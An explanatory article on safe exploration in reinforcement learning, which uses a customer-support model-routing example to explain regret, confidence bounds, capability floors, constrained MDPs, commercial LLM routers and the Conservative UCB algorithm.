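# Safe exploration: how a learning agent can try cheaper options without falling below a minimum quality

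## What is safe exploration, and what did the 2016 paper ask for?

Safe exploration means learning by trial and error while staying within stated limits throughout the learning process. The problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts. Such a program often cannot find out what an action does without trying it, and some attempts go badly. Researchers had studied safe exploration for years when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) included it in a list of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper gave the example of an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Olah (2016) announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*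 and called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

The same problem arises without a robot. Suppose a company's program sends every customer-support ticket to a strong, expensive language model, and the answers are good. A cheaper model might do as well on many of the tickets, perhaps most. Nobody knows which ones, and the surest way to find out is to try the cheaper model on some real tickets, which means some customers will get worse answers.

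### The basic terms

The ticket program is an agent, meaning that it observes a situation and picks an action, which here is the choice of model to answer the ticket. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as "password resets go to the cheap model, everything else to the strong one". The reward is the number that scores a result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a resolved ticket is worth one dollar, an answer from the strong model costs 30 cents, and an answer from the cheap model costs 5 cents. The strong model resolves 90% of tickets, so its average reward is 60 cents. If the cheap model resolves 80%, its average reward is 75 cents, but the agent has no estimate of that 80% when it starts.

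Exploration is taking an action partly to learn what it does, even though another looks better on present evidence. The simplest setting for it is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and sees only the result of the option it chose. For example, if the strong model answers a ticket, the agent never learns what the cheap model would have written. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) recounts that the original application was designing medical trials that would yield useful data with as little harm to patients as possible, so concern about who might be harmed by exploration dates from the start of the field.

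In a bandit problem, each ticket is separate and no choice affects a later one. Many tickets are instead multi-step problems, where each action changes the situation for the next. The agent might look up an account, ask the customer a question, change a setting, and issue a refund. An early mistake can look harmless at the time and still spoil all the steps that follow.

Regret measures how well an agent learns. It is the total lost by not having made the best choice from the start. Slivkins writes it as

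$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t),$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $\mu^*$ the average reward of the best option and $\mu(a_t)$ the average reward of the option chosen in round $t$. With the figures above, an agent that never tries the cheap model loses 15 cents a ticket, or $1,500 over 10,000 tickets. An agent that switches over after 2,000 tickets loses $300. So regret rightly counts a refusal to explore as a loss. It is no guarantee of quality, though. The agent with the least regret in this example sends everything to the cheap model, and the share of resolved tickets drops from 90% to 80%. If the company cannot accept 80%, somebody has to state that limit separately.

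The last term is the confidence bound, a value that the true quality of an option lies above (a lower bound) or below (an upper bound) with a stated probability. Slivkins takes the average result so far and adds or subtracts a radius of $\sqrt{2 \ln T / n}$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds and $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried the option. Over 10,000 tickets, a cheap model that has resolved 80 of its first 100 gets a radius of 43 percentage points, so its true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 100%. After 1,000 tickets at the same rate, the range is 66% to 94%. These intervals are very conservative. The chance that any of them ever misses the true rate is at most $2/T^2$, or one in fifty million, and a company could reasonably accept narrower ones. But halving the width always takes four times as many trials, each on a real ticket.

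### Why ordinary exploration ignores danger

Amodei and colleagues classify accidents by where the design went wrong, and they place safe exploration among the cases where the designer has specified the right objective. The system would behave well if its beliefs were correct, but it does harm because it acts on too little information, as any exploring agent must. In an Atari game, the damage is limited to losing some score or running into an enemy. Outside games, a bad choice can destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave.

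They single out two common ways of exploring that make no attempt to avoid this. The first, epsilon-greedy, usually picks the option with the best average but, with a small probability epsilon, picks at random. If epsilon is 10% and there are two models, one ticket in twenty goes to the cheap model by chance alone, whether it is a password reset or a threat of legal action. Slivkins also faults the method for scheduling trials without regard to their results, so an option that has failed repeatedly keeps its share of the random picks. In the standard analysis, epsilon shrinks over time, which makes the trials rarer but does not make each one safer.

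Optimistic exploration responds to results, but it favours options it has tried less. The bandit version picks whichever option has the highest upper confidence bound. Say the strong model has resolved 90% of 5,000 tickets, and the cheap model 60 of 100. If only resolved tickets count, the strong model's upper bound is about 96% and the cheap model's is 103%. A rate of 103% is impossible, but the rule only compares the two numbers, so it sends the next ticket to the cheap model. At the same success rate, it would keep doing so until the cheap model had answered about 140 tickets. This is a sound way to keep regret low, and Slivkins proves that it is close to the best possible. R-max, the algorithm that Amodei and colleagues name, applies the idea to multi-step problems. In *R-MAX*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) start the agent with a model of the world in which every action in every situation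 returns the highest possible reward. A ticket agent built this way would initially expect that reward for deleting a customer's account. The agent corrects its model as observations come in.

A more sophisticated strategy may be worse still. Random picks are a poor way to learn in multi-step problems, because a useful discovery often takes a series of unusual actions. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) tested this on a chain of states with the large reward at the far end. On a chain of length $N$, any strategy that does not plan its exploration over several steps needs an expected $99 + 2^{N-11}$ episodes or more to learn, which the paper describes as a conservative lower bound. At length 31 that is over a million episodes. The paper's method keeps several estimates of how good each action is, draws one at random at the start of each episode,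 and follows it throughout. It learned successfully on long chains, and across 49 Atari games it reached human performance 30% faster on average than the standard method.

Amodei and colleagues cite this work but warn that a coherently chosen bad policy "may be more insidious than mere random actions". They give the point one sentence and no experiment, so it is a conjecture, though a plausible one. A ticket agent that explores at random makes an odd move amid otherwise sound work, and the next step may well correct it. An agent that commits for a whole day to the policy "refund first, check the order later" makes a mistake that each later step builds on, and the log looks orderly.

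An agent can avoid a danger only if the danger can be predicted, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that this is often easy. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers could buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer. An agent that explores by trying actions at random, or by assuming that untried actions are good, has no way to use such knowledge.

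In practice, engineers write the safeguards by hand. A robot helicopter that comes too close to the ground can override its learned policy with a fixed sequence, such as spinning its propellers to gain altitude. Amodei and colleagues say this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They doubt that it extends to an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, where there are too many possible failures to list. Even for the helicopter, they add, a more principled method would spare the designers some helicopter-specific work. Support tickets fall between the helicopter and the power grid. It is easy to write a good rule that the cheap model may not issue refunds above $100, but hard to write one that stops every reply that misstates a warranty or reveals something about another customer.

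### Six routes

Amodei and colleagues consider safe exploration arguably the most studied problem on their list. They refer readers to existing surveys for a full review and outline six general approaches.

One approach is to change what the agent maximises. The usual target is the expected total reward, and an average can hide a rare disaster behind many small gains. Under a risk-sensitive criterion, the agent instead optimises its worst case, keeps the probability of very bad performance small, or is penalised for variance. Two ticket policies with the same average reward would then no longer count as equal if one of them occasionally wipes an account. In 2016 nobody had tested these methods with deep neural networks, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested that some of them would carry over, and pointed to new work on estimating a network's uncertainty that could help. But a risk-sensitive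 criterion needs some estimate of how likely the rare disaster is, and an agent that has just started learning has little to base one on.

Demonstrations reduce the need to explore. The agent learns from records of an expert's near-optimal behaviour, either by copying the behaviour or by inferring the goal behind it. If the agent has to learn more afterwards, the demonstrated behaviour can serve as a baseline, with a limit on how far exploration may stray from it. The ticket company can use every answer the strong model has given as a demonstration of what a good answer looks like. These demonstrations can narrow the trials, but the company still has to test the cheap model to find out whether it can produce such answers.

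Trials can also take place in simulation, where a crash does no damage. Amodei and colleagues note that training robots in simulators was already common, but they expect that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures a complicated situation perfectly. They suggest learning about the dangers in simulation and then acting more conservatively outside it. For tickets, the cheap model could answer last month's queue again without anyone sending the replies. However, this replay can't show how customers would have responded to those replies.

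The fourth route, bounded exploration, leaves the agent free inside a region where even the worst action does limited or repairable harm. A quadcopter high above the ground may try what it likes, because a person or another policy has time to rescue it. If the agent has a model of the environment, it can also predict whether an action would take it out of the safe region. The paper mentions several ways to define that region, and the best known goes back to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012). Earlier methods with strong guarantees tended to assume ergodicity, which means that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. They therefore restrict the agent to policies that preserve its ability to return, and they tested the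 method on a simulated exploration of Martian terrain. Whether an action can be undone also matters for software agents, and *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes reversibility classes for their actions. In the ticket queue, an email stays inside the safe region during the hour it is held as a draft and leaves the region once it is sent.

Trusted policy oversight requires a policy the designers trust and a model of the environment, rather than a map of the safe region. The agent may take any action from which, according to that model, the trusted policy could recover. For example, it may dive towards the ground as long as it can pull out in time. This approach is closest to the ticket example because the company already has a trusted policy. The strong model is its default option, meaning the setting in use to which the agent can return at any time. The cheap model could therefore open a conversation,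 provided that the strong one could still take over before anything irreversible happened. This protection depends on someone knowing when it would be too late for the strong model to rescue a conversation.

The last route is human oversight, in which the agent checks potentially unsafe actions with a person. Amodei and colleagues note that the agent may need to take too many exploratory actions for people to review, or take them too fast for people to judge. Suppose the company gets 10,000 tickets a day and explores on 5% of them. At two minutes a check, the reviews take nearly 17 hours a day, and the wages may well exceed the savings. The agent could ask only about the risky cases, but it would then have to judge well which exploratory actions are risky and which it can safely take on its own. Amodei and colleagues name this as a key challenge, and it is hard because an agent explores when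 it does not yet know what its actions do. Their other challenge is to find something safe for the agent to do while it waits for the answer. A helicopter in mid-manoeuvre may have no suitable action, but a ticket agent can usually hand the ticket to the strong model.

Elsewhere, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that systems that only output recommendations typically have limited potential to cause harm, compared with systems that exert direct control. It does not list this as a seventh route, although letting an agent advise before it decides is an obvious way to use the idea.

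### The test environments

Amodei and colleagues asked for experiments in a suite of toy environments where careless agents come to harm, but where the dangers follow enough of a pattern that a clever agent could foresee them. Autonomous helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations were already similar, but their catastrophes might be idiosyncratic, so an agent could learn to avoid only those. They wanted a broad set of environments, with both physical and abstract catastrophes, and eventually a single architecture that could learn to avoid them all.

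Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built a modest version the following year. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small worlds, none larger than ten cells by ten, that cover eight safety problems. In the one for safe exploration, the agent is a robot on an island that has to walk to a goal without touching the water, which breaks it and ends the episode. At every step the agent receives its distance from the nearest water as side information, and it has to keep that distance above zero throughout, including while it is still learning.

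Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to solve the island environment, but stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. The agents had access to their distance from the water, but it had no effect because neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling such a constraint. Leike and colleagues note that these algorithms weren't designed with such problems in mind, so the result is a weaker criticism of them than it may seem. It still shows why the timing of an evaluation matters, because testing only the finished agents would have shown that both reach the goal without revealing how often they had entered the water during training. The researchers also caution that their tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that it is absent.

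### No single definition, and nothing about savings

Amodei and colleagues give no single formal definition of safe exploration. They mention three candidates under bounded exploration alone: staying where actions are reversible, keeping the probability of a huge negative reward small, and obeying a separate safety function with high probability. The field had not agreed on a definition at the time. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also describes the problem as open, with several proposed definitions of safety. A year later, Leike and colleagues listed three formulations: a high probability of getting back to a safe state, a minimum reward, and a side constraint. They chose the side constraint for their island environment.

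The 2016 paper does not discuss trading quality against cost. It does discuss objectives that take too long to evaluate often, such as asking a person whether the office is really clean after every sweep, but none of its examples involves an agent that explores to save money. Treating the choice of a cheaper model as safe exploration therefore extends the account given by Amodei and colleagues. Their definition of exploration and their trusted policy carry over unchanged, but their idea of harm fits less well. They write mostly about catastrophes, meaning single, identifiable events such as a crash. A cheap model that resolves 80% of tickets where the strong one resolved 90% may never cause such an event, but over 10,000 tickets it leaves a thousand more customers without an answer. To prevent this, the company needs a minimum quality for ordinary work, called a capability floor. Of the three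 formulations that Leike and colleagues list, the minimum reward is closest to a capability floor, but only if the reward measures quality alone. In the ticket example, the reward also counts the money saved, so the cheap model easily passes a minimum of 60 cents.

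## What is a capability floor, and how is it written down?

A capability floor is the minimum quality for the agent's work, and it has to be written as a number or a rule. "Answers must stay good" is too vague, because two people could look at the same week of tickets and disagree about whether it passed. To make it precise, the company has to decide what to compare quality with, which tickets to average over, how sure it wants to be that the floor is met, and whether the floor applies while the agent is learning.

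In the formulas below, $q(x,a)$ is the expected quality of option $a$ on request $x$. For the ticket company, that is the probability that model $a$ resolves ticket $x$. $Q(\pi)$ is the average quality over all traffic when the policy $\pi$ picks the options, and $\tau$ is the floor.

### Compared with what?

A floor can be an absolute score, a fraction of the default option's quality, or a fraction of the best available option's quality. For the ticket company, these floors are currently almost the same because its default (the strong model, at 90%) is also its best option. They can diverge if the options or their quality change. The allowed loss in the table is 5%, so $\alpha = 0.05$. The policy of always using the default is $\pi_0$.

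| Floor | Formula | Today | A new model resolves 96% | Tickets get harder and the strong model drops to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | $Q(\pi) \ge \tau$ | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Fraction of the default | $Q(\pi) \ge (1-\alpha)\,Q(\pi_0)$ | 85.5% | 85.5% | 76% |
| Fraction of the best | $Q(\pi) \ge (1-\alpha)\max_a Q(a)$ | 85.5% | 91.2% | 76% |

When the 96% model arrives, the strong model falls below the best-option floor, although its answers are as good as before. When tickets get harder, neither model can reach the absolute floor, so the company needs a fallback rule, such as passing tickets to a person. An absolute floor suits a promise to customers, while a default-relative floor suits the narrower promise that looking for savings will not make the service much worse than it would otherwise have been. Conservative bandits, the subject of the next section, use the default-relative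 floor. Bandits with a cost subsidy measure loss relative to the best option.

A floor set as a percentage of a score can also be looser than it sounds. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) point out in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* that keeping 95% of the quality of a model that is 99% accurate permits an accuracy of 94.05%. The error rate rises from 1% to 5.95%, nearly six times as high. The problem is worse for scores with no natural zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, a score of 4.0 is 89% of a score of 4.5. If the same scale is relabelled 0 to 4, those scores become 3.0 and 3.5, and the ratio falls to 86%. A floor at 88% would therefore accept the answers on the first scale and reject the same answers on the second. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend stating the allowed loss in percentage points of accuracy, or as excess loss in whatever unit matters for the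 decision.

### One ticket, one class or the average

All the formulas so far limit only an average, so they allow a disaster on one ticket or one kind of ticket. Suppose 500 of 10,000 tickets are billing disputes. The agent could fail all of them, resolve 90% of the rest, and still score 85.5%, above an absolute floor of 85%. Elbakoury and colleagues give a starker case. The expensive model is always right and the cheap one is right 99% of the time, but all the cheap model's errors fall on a single type of question about drug interactions. Sending everything to the cheap model keeps 99% of the quality but gets every one of those questions wrong. They consider this concentration of errors common in practice. For instance, a program trained mostly on one language to estimate difficulty is likely to misjudge requests in others.

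The remedy is a floor for each class $s$ of request:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q(x,\pi(x)) \mid x \in s\big] \ge \tau_s \quad \text{for every class } s.$$

Setting a separate floor for each class of ticket stops good answers on password resets from offsetting bad answers on billing disputes. The company then has to define the classes and measure quality in each one using fewer tickets. Good answers can still offset bad ones within a class, so how the company defines the classes matters a great deal. If a class must always go to the strong model, Elbakoury and colleagues advise writing that as a direct rule. A quality floor would allow a cheaper model as soon as it matched the strong one.

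The strictest version sets the floor for every ticket: $q(x,\pi(x)) \ge \tau$ for all $x$. Even the strong model fails on one ticket in ten, so the floor can only apply to the chance of success, which nobody observes for an individual ticket. *A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing* (2025) shows how restrictive such a guarantee is when it makes no assumptions about the data. On almost any input where the cheap model's loss exceeds the target, the router (a program that decides which model each request gets) may use that model only with a small, preset probability. A guarantee that holds only on average saves more money because it allows higher error rates on particular inputs.

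A per-ticket floor can also direct money to a less useful upgrade. Elbakoury and colleagues compare two equally common request types that cost the same to upgrade. A better model would raise the first from 0.79 to 0.80 and the second from 0.81 to 1.00, but a floor of 0.80 requires only the first upgrade. Still, the class floor seems the best compromise for support tickets, with direct rules for the few classes where a failure would be very damaging.

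### On average or with high probability

Suppose a small company handles 100 tickets a day, its agent's true rate is 87%, and the floor is 85%. In expectation the agent complies. Chance alone will nevertheless push it below 85% on more than one day in five. If the company has promised 85% every day, it needs a different formula:

$$\Pr\big[\text{share resolved in a day} \ge \tau\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

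With $\delta = 0.05$, the agent may miss the floor on one day in twenty. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) describes a router with this kind of constraint. The router minimises cost while learning what each user likes, and it keeps a running total of how far satisfaction has fallen short.

There is a separate uncertainty about the true rate itself, which the company knows only from a sample. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, measured how much this matters. They used RouterBench, a public collection of recorded model answers and prices, and wrote service contracts with two limits: a maximum loss on the requests that the router answers, and a minimum share of requests that it has to answer at all. For each of 19 task families they built a menu of routers on one part of the data, picked the cheapest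 one that passed on a second part, and tested it on the rest. In 32% of the cases where a router went into service, it broke the contract, by 3.15 percentage points on average. (More than half of the violations were of the answering requirement alone, so the failure rate for quality by itself is lower.)

The cheapest router that passes a quality floor in testing can still breach it in deployment, partly because it tends to sit close to the limit and partly because the search favours routers that passed by luck. Checking the chosen router on separate data still left 21% of deployments in breach. A safety margin worked much better. Hu and colleagues reduced breaches to 7% by requiring a margin of five points, and to 2% with ten, though this meant somewhat fewer deployments and costlier routers. A floor that has to hold in practice should therefore apply to the lower confidence bound of quality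 rather than the measured rate. *Robust Batch-Level Query Routing for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to predictions by scoring each model at the bottom of its predicted range. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses two numbers, a maximum rate of violations among the cheaply handled requests and the probability that this maximum holds.

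### Safe at the end or safe throughout

Safe reinforcement learning has a standard way to write limits for multi-step problems, the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible situations, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one situation to the next, and a reward $r$ for each step. The constrained version adds a harm signal $h$ and a limit $\xi$ on its expected total:

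$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t h(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \xi,$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less. For the ticket agent, $r$ could be the money saved at each step and $h$ could be 1 for an unresolved ticket and 0 otherwise. Over 100 tickets, without discounting, $\xi = 15$ is the same thing as an average floor of 85%.

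*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven forms of constraint, including this one. Others limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe situation, or require harm to stay below a threshold at every step with certainty. A limit on the expected number of wiped accounts also limits the probability of wiping any, because that probability is never greater than the expected number. If the agent wipes 0.01 accounts a month on average, the chance that it wipes any in a given month is at most 1%. The reverse does not hold, because a 1% chance per month is compatible with an average of one wiped account a month if the bad month destroys a hundred. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a suitable limit on total harm can imply a limit on probability, but that the two are not equivalent.

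Limits that must hold at every step are much harder for a learning agent to meet. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that engineers often enforce them from outside the agent, with a filter that blocks unsafe actions. Such limits suit rules like "never delete an account without confirmation", but not resolving tickets, because no available model resolves every ticket.

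None of these formulas requires safety during learning unless someone adds that. The constraint applies to a policy $\pi$, and it is easy to read $\pi$ as the policy that the agent ends up with. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy in use at round $t$, out of $T$ rounds. A safe final policy means

$$Q(\pi_T) \ge \tau,$$

whereas safe learning means

$$Q(\pi_t) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, T.$$

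*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) calls this the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general. Wachi and colleagues list roughly eighteen algorithms for the standard form when the agent learns by acting in its environment, and only one has a guarantee during training. Several of the best known have no formal safety guarantee at all. Algorithms for step-by-step limits usually do have a guarantee during training.

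A floor on the running average, $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} Q(\pi_i) \ge \tau$ at every $t$, falls between these two. It lets the agent offset later bad work with earlier good work. If the company checks the average only at the end, however, the agent can do the bad work first. For example, it could resolve 65% of the first 2,000 tickets with a very cheap model and then 90% of the other 8,000, for an overall average of exactly 85%. The agent would pass both this check and a check of its final policy, even though 700 of the first 2,000 customers went without an answer.

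### Why a weight is not a floor

A floor is one of three common ways to pose the tradeoff between quality and cost. Writing $C(\pi)$ for average cost, $b$ for a budget and $w$ for a weight, they are:

$$\min_\pi C(\pi) \;\text{ subject to }\; Q(\pi) \ge \tau$$

$$\max_\pi Q(\pi) \;\text{ subject to }\; C(\pi) \le b$$

$$\max_\pi \; Q(\pi) - w\,C(\pi)$$

Suppose model A has quality 0.90 and costs 10, B has quality 0.85 and costs 3, and C has quality 0.60 and costs 1. If the score is quality minus 0.05 times cost, A scores 0.40, B scores 0.70 and C scores 0.55, so the agent picks B. If B's price rises to 7, its score falls to 0.50 and the agent switches to C. Quality drops from 0.85 to 0.60, though nobody decided that 0.60 was acceptable. A floor of 0.81, which is 90% of the best quality, would have ruled out C and kept B.

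| Rule | B costs 3 | B costs 7 | B costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model with quality of at least 0.81 | B | B | B |
| Best model costing at most 5 | B | C | C |
| Highest quality minus 0.05 times cost | B | C | C |

A different weight would have selected B at a price of 7, since any weight between about 0.017 and 0.042 does. Elbakoury and colleagues show more generally that the best policy under an average floor maximises a weighted sum, with the weight tuned until the floor just holds. But the right weight depends on the prices, so someone has to find it again whenever they change. At a price of 9, no weight selects B, because it would need a weight below 0.031 to beat C and above 0.05 to beat A. The floor still selects B, because 9 is less than 10.

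(The table assumes that the floor applies to the model chosen for each request. Under an average floor, the cheapest plan at a price of 7 is to send 84% of requests to B and 16% to C, which comes out at exactly 0.81 and costs 6.04. An agent that minimises cost will use all the slack that the floor leaves it.)

A penalty for falling short of the floor may not enforce it either. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, the floor is 0.950, one model reaches 0.949 for $0.0006, and another reaches 0.950 for $0.015. With a penalty of $2 per unit of shortfall, the model below the floor is still far cheaper in total. The penalty would have to exceed $14.40 per unit to change the choice. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025), which describes a weight-based router, leaves hard constraints to future work because they don't fit easily into its objective as penalties.

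Weights are appropriate when the company knows what each outcome is worth. If a resolved ticket is worth one dollar and an unresolved one costs the company nothing more, the weighted sum is its profit, and a floor can only reduce that. A floor also doesn't take cost into account. If A and B both became a hundred times as expensive, a company following the first rule in the table would keep paying. Anyone who sets a floor therefore also needs a spending limit, and a person to decide what happens when the two conflict.

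### What current routers use

Routers from 2025 and 2026 use all of these forms. Feng, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *IPR*, describe a router from Amazon that uses a fraction of the best option, prompt by prompt. A small model predicts the quality $\hat r_c$ that each candidate $c$ would reach on the prompt. The user sets a tolerance $\tau$ between 0 and 1 (here the permitted loss and not the floor), and the router picks the cheapest candidate with

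$$\hat r_c \ge (1-\tau)\,\max_{c'} \hat r_{c'}.$$

The router accepts any model whose predicted quality on a prompt is within a set tolerance of the best prediction for that prompt. The best candidate always passes, so the router never runs out of options. But if the best prediction is only 0.40, a 10% tolerance accepts 0.36. In tests on the Claude family, one version of the router cut costs by 43.9% at the same overall quality as the strongest model, and by 73.0% at 95% of that quality. Its predictions were off by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than the whole margin at a 5% tolerance, although errors that affect all candidates equally would cancel out.

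Two commercial services work in a similar way. Microsoft's model router picks the cheapest model within a band below the best one for the prompt, about 1% to 2% in the default mode and 5% to 6% in the cost-saving mode. AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock* describes a router for which the customer names a fallback model and a "response quality difference" that another model has to exceed before the router switches to it. If the fallback is the cheaper model, a difference of 10% means that the router uses it for every request on which the stronger model is less than 10% better. The setting then limits how far quality can fall below the best option, as Microsoft's band does, although it looks like a floor relative to a default.

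The router in *R2-ROUTER* (Xue, Lou and colleagues, 2026) chooses a model and a maximum answer length together by maximising $(1-\lambda)Q - \lambda C$, where $Q$ is predicted quality, $C$ is cost and the user sets the weight $\lambda$. This score includes no minimum quality. The router matched the quality of other routers at a quarter to a fifth of the cost, because a strong model with a short answer is sometimes the best value. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) treats the same weighted score as the general form for evaluating routers. *LLMRank* (2025) has a "balanced" setting with a weight of 1,000 and a cost-saving setting with a weight of 100,000, but users can't tell from these weights what accuracy to expect.

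Bhatti, Vaddina and Birru (2026) make that complaint in *PROTEUS* and let the operator set an absolute accuracy target instead. During training, a weight on accuracy rises when a batch of requests falls short of the target and falls when accuracy exceeds it, so the router learns which choices suit each target. The router met the target at every level tested on two benchmarks, while a rival also trained with a constraint did so 22% of the time. On one benchmark, only 67% of the results were within five points of the target. Since none fell short, the rest must have overshot, and the operator would have paid for more accuracy than they asked for. The weight also stays fixed after training, so the router cannot adjust it if live traffic is harder than the training data.

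### Who should set the number?

With Microsoft's router, the vendor sets the band. According to Microsoft, the customer picks the mode and the list of allowed models, and the platform makes the routing decisions. For critical work such as legal review or medical summaries, Microsoft recommends the mode that ignores cost. Since the band is set relative to the best model available, it moves when the list of models changes. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reports that an update added new models and removed four, and that customers on default settings received the change automatically. Customers who had chosen their own list of models did not receive it automatically.

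Bhatti and colleagues would take the number from the service contract, with perhaps 95% for a premium customer and 75% for an economy one. Whoever writes the contract still has to choose the number. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, propose inferring the limit from human comparisons and safe-or-unsafe labels when people can't name it but recognise bad work when they see it. They warn that the standard statistical model for comparisons gets the ranking right but can underestimate the average harm when a few cases are far worse than the rest. A limit based on that underestimate would be too loose.

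The ticket company can set its floor by weighing savings against failures. Moving a random ticket from the strong model to the cheap one saves 25 cents and adds a 10% chance of failure, so the company saves $2.50 for each additional customer left without an answer. The person responsible for customer service should decide whether that is a good trade and how many such customers a day are tolerable. If 300 in 10,000 are tolerable, the floor is three percentage points below the strong model's success rate. The company should write the floor down before anyone sees the trial results, as Hu and colleagues did with their contracts, because it will be tempting to lower the floor if a cheap model narrowly misses it.

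A complete version might be: "In every class of ticket, from the first day of the trial, the share resolved is at most three percentage points below the strong model's, with 95% confidence." With 1,000 tickets on each side and success rates near 90%, the measured gap can be no larger than about 0.8 points, because sampling error takes up the other 2.2.

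## How can an agent try cheaper options while staying above its default?

If the floor is slightly below the default, the agent builds up a small surplus each time it uses the default, and that surplus can cover losses from trials. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. In its example, a company called Zonlex earns money from clicks on its website. The manager suspects that other page designs would earn more, but the company cannot afford to lose over 10% of its revenue at any point. An ordinary bandit algorithm experiments most at the start, when Zonlex has no surplus to cover the losses. Testing new designs on only 10% of the traffic would limit the loss, but it can take very long to tell apart two designs that earn almost the same.

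### The quality reserve

Wu and colleagues set the floor relative to the default and apply it to the running total:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{a_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Here $\mu_{a_s}$ is the expected quality of the option chosen in round $s$, $\mu_0$ is the default's expected quality and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. The condition must hold after every round, not only at the end. It concerns expected quality, so an unlucky run of tickets does not violate it.

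The quality reserve (Wu and colleagues call it the budget) is the difference between the two sides:

$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{a_s} - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t.$$

If tickets have become harder and the strong model resolves only 80% of them, a tolerance of 5% puts the floor at 0.76. Each ticket sent to the strong model then adds 0.04 to the reserve. A ticket sent to another model changes the reserve by that model's quality minus 0.76. The agent doesn't know this quality, so it uses the lower confidence bound.

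| Lower bound for the new model | Effect of one trial on the reserve | Default tickets needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untested) | −0.76 | 19 |
| 0.40 | −0.36 | 9 |
| 0.70 | −0.06 | 1.5 |
| 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | +0.04 | 0 |

An agent that starts with an empty reserve therefore sends 19 tickets to the strong model before its first trial. At a lower bound of 0.70, three tickets sent to the strong model add enough to the reserve for two trials. Once the bound reaches 0.76, trials no longer draw on the reserve.

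### Conservative UCB, step by step

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, Conservative UCB, repeats four steps in every round:

1. Compute an upper and a lower confidence bound for each option from the results so far. No lower bound goes below zero. If the company knows the default's quality from long use, both of its bounds equal 0.80.
2. Find the option with the highest upper bound, as the ordinary optimistic algorithm (UCB) would.
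3. Compute what the reserve would be after playing that option, with every trial valued at its option's current lower bound.
4. If the result is zero or more, play the option. Otherwise, play the default.

Writing $\ell_i(t)$ for the lower bound of option $i$ in round $t$ and $j$ for the option under consideration, the quantity in step 3 is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \ell_{a_s}(t) + \ell_j(t) - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t.$$

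If all the confidence intervals contain the true values, the real reserve is at least as large as this number, and the floor holds in every round. The agent sets the probability that all the intervals contain the true values, for example at 95%.

The sum uses $\ell_{a_s}(t)$, the current lower bound, rather than the bound at the time of the trial, so Conservative UCB revalues all past trials as new results come in. Suppose the new model has resolved 78% of 2,000 trial tickets. With the simplest interval in the paper, scaled to yes-or-no results, its lower bound is about 0.70, and the trials together count as 120 against the reserve. If each trial were still valued at the bound from when it took place, the total would be about 240, because the bound was close to zero during the early trials. Making up the difference would take another 3,000 default tickets.

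A model that resolves 78% of tickets is above the floor, so trying it never endangers the guarantee. But because the agent doesn't know the model's quality, it still needs about 4,800 default tickets in all before it can continue the trials without more of them. It needs only about 840 for a model that resolves 84%, and the number is highest for models close to the floor.

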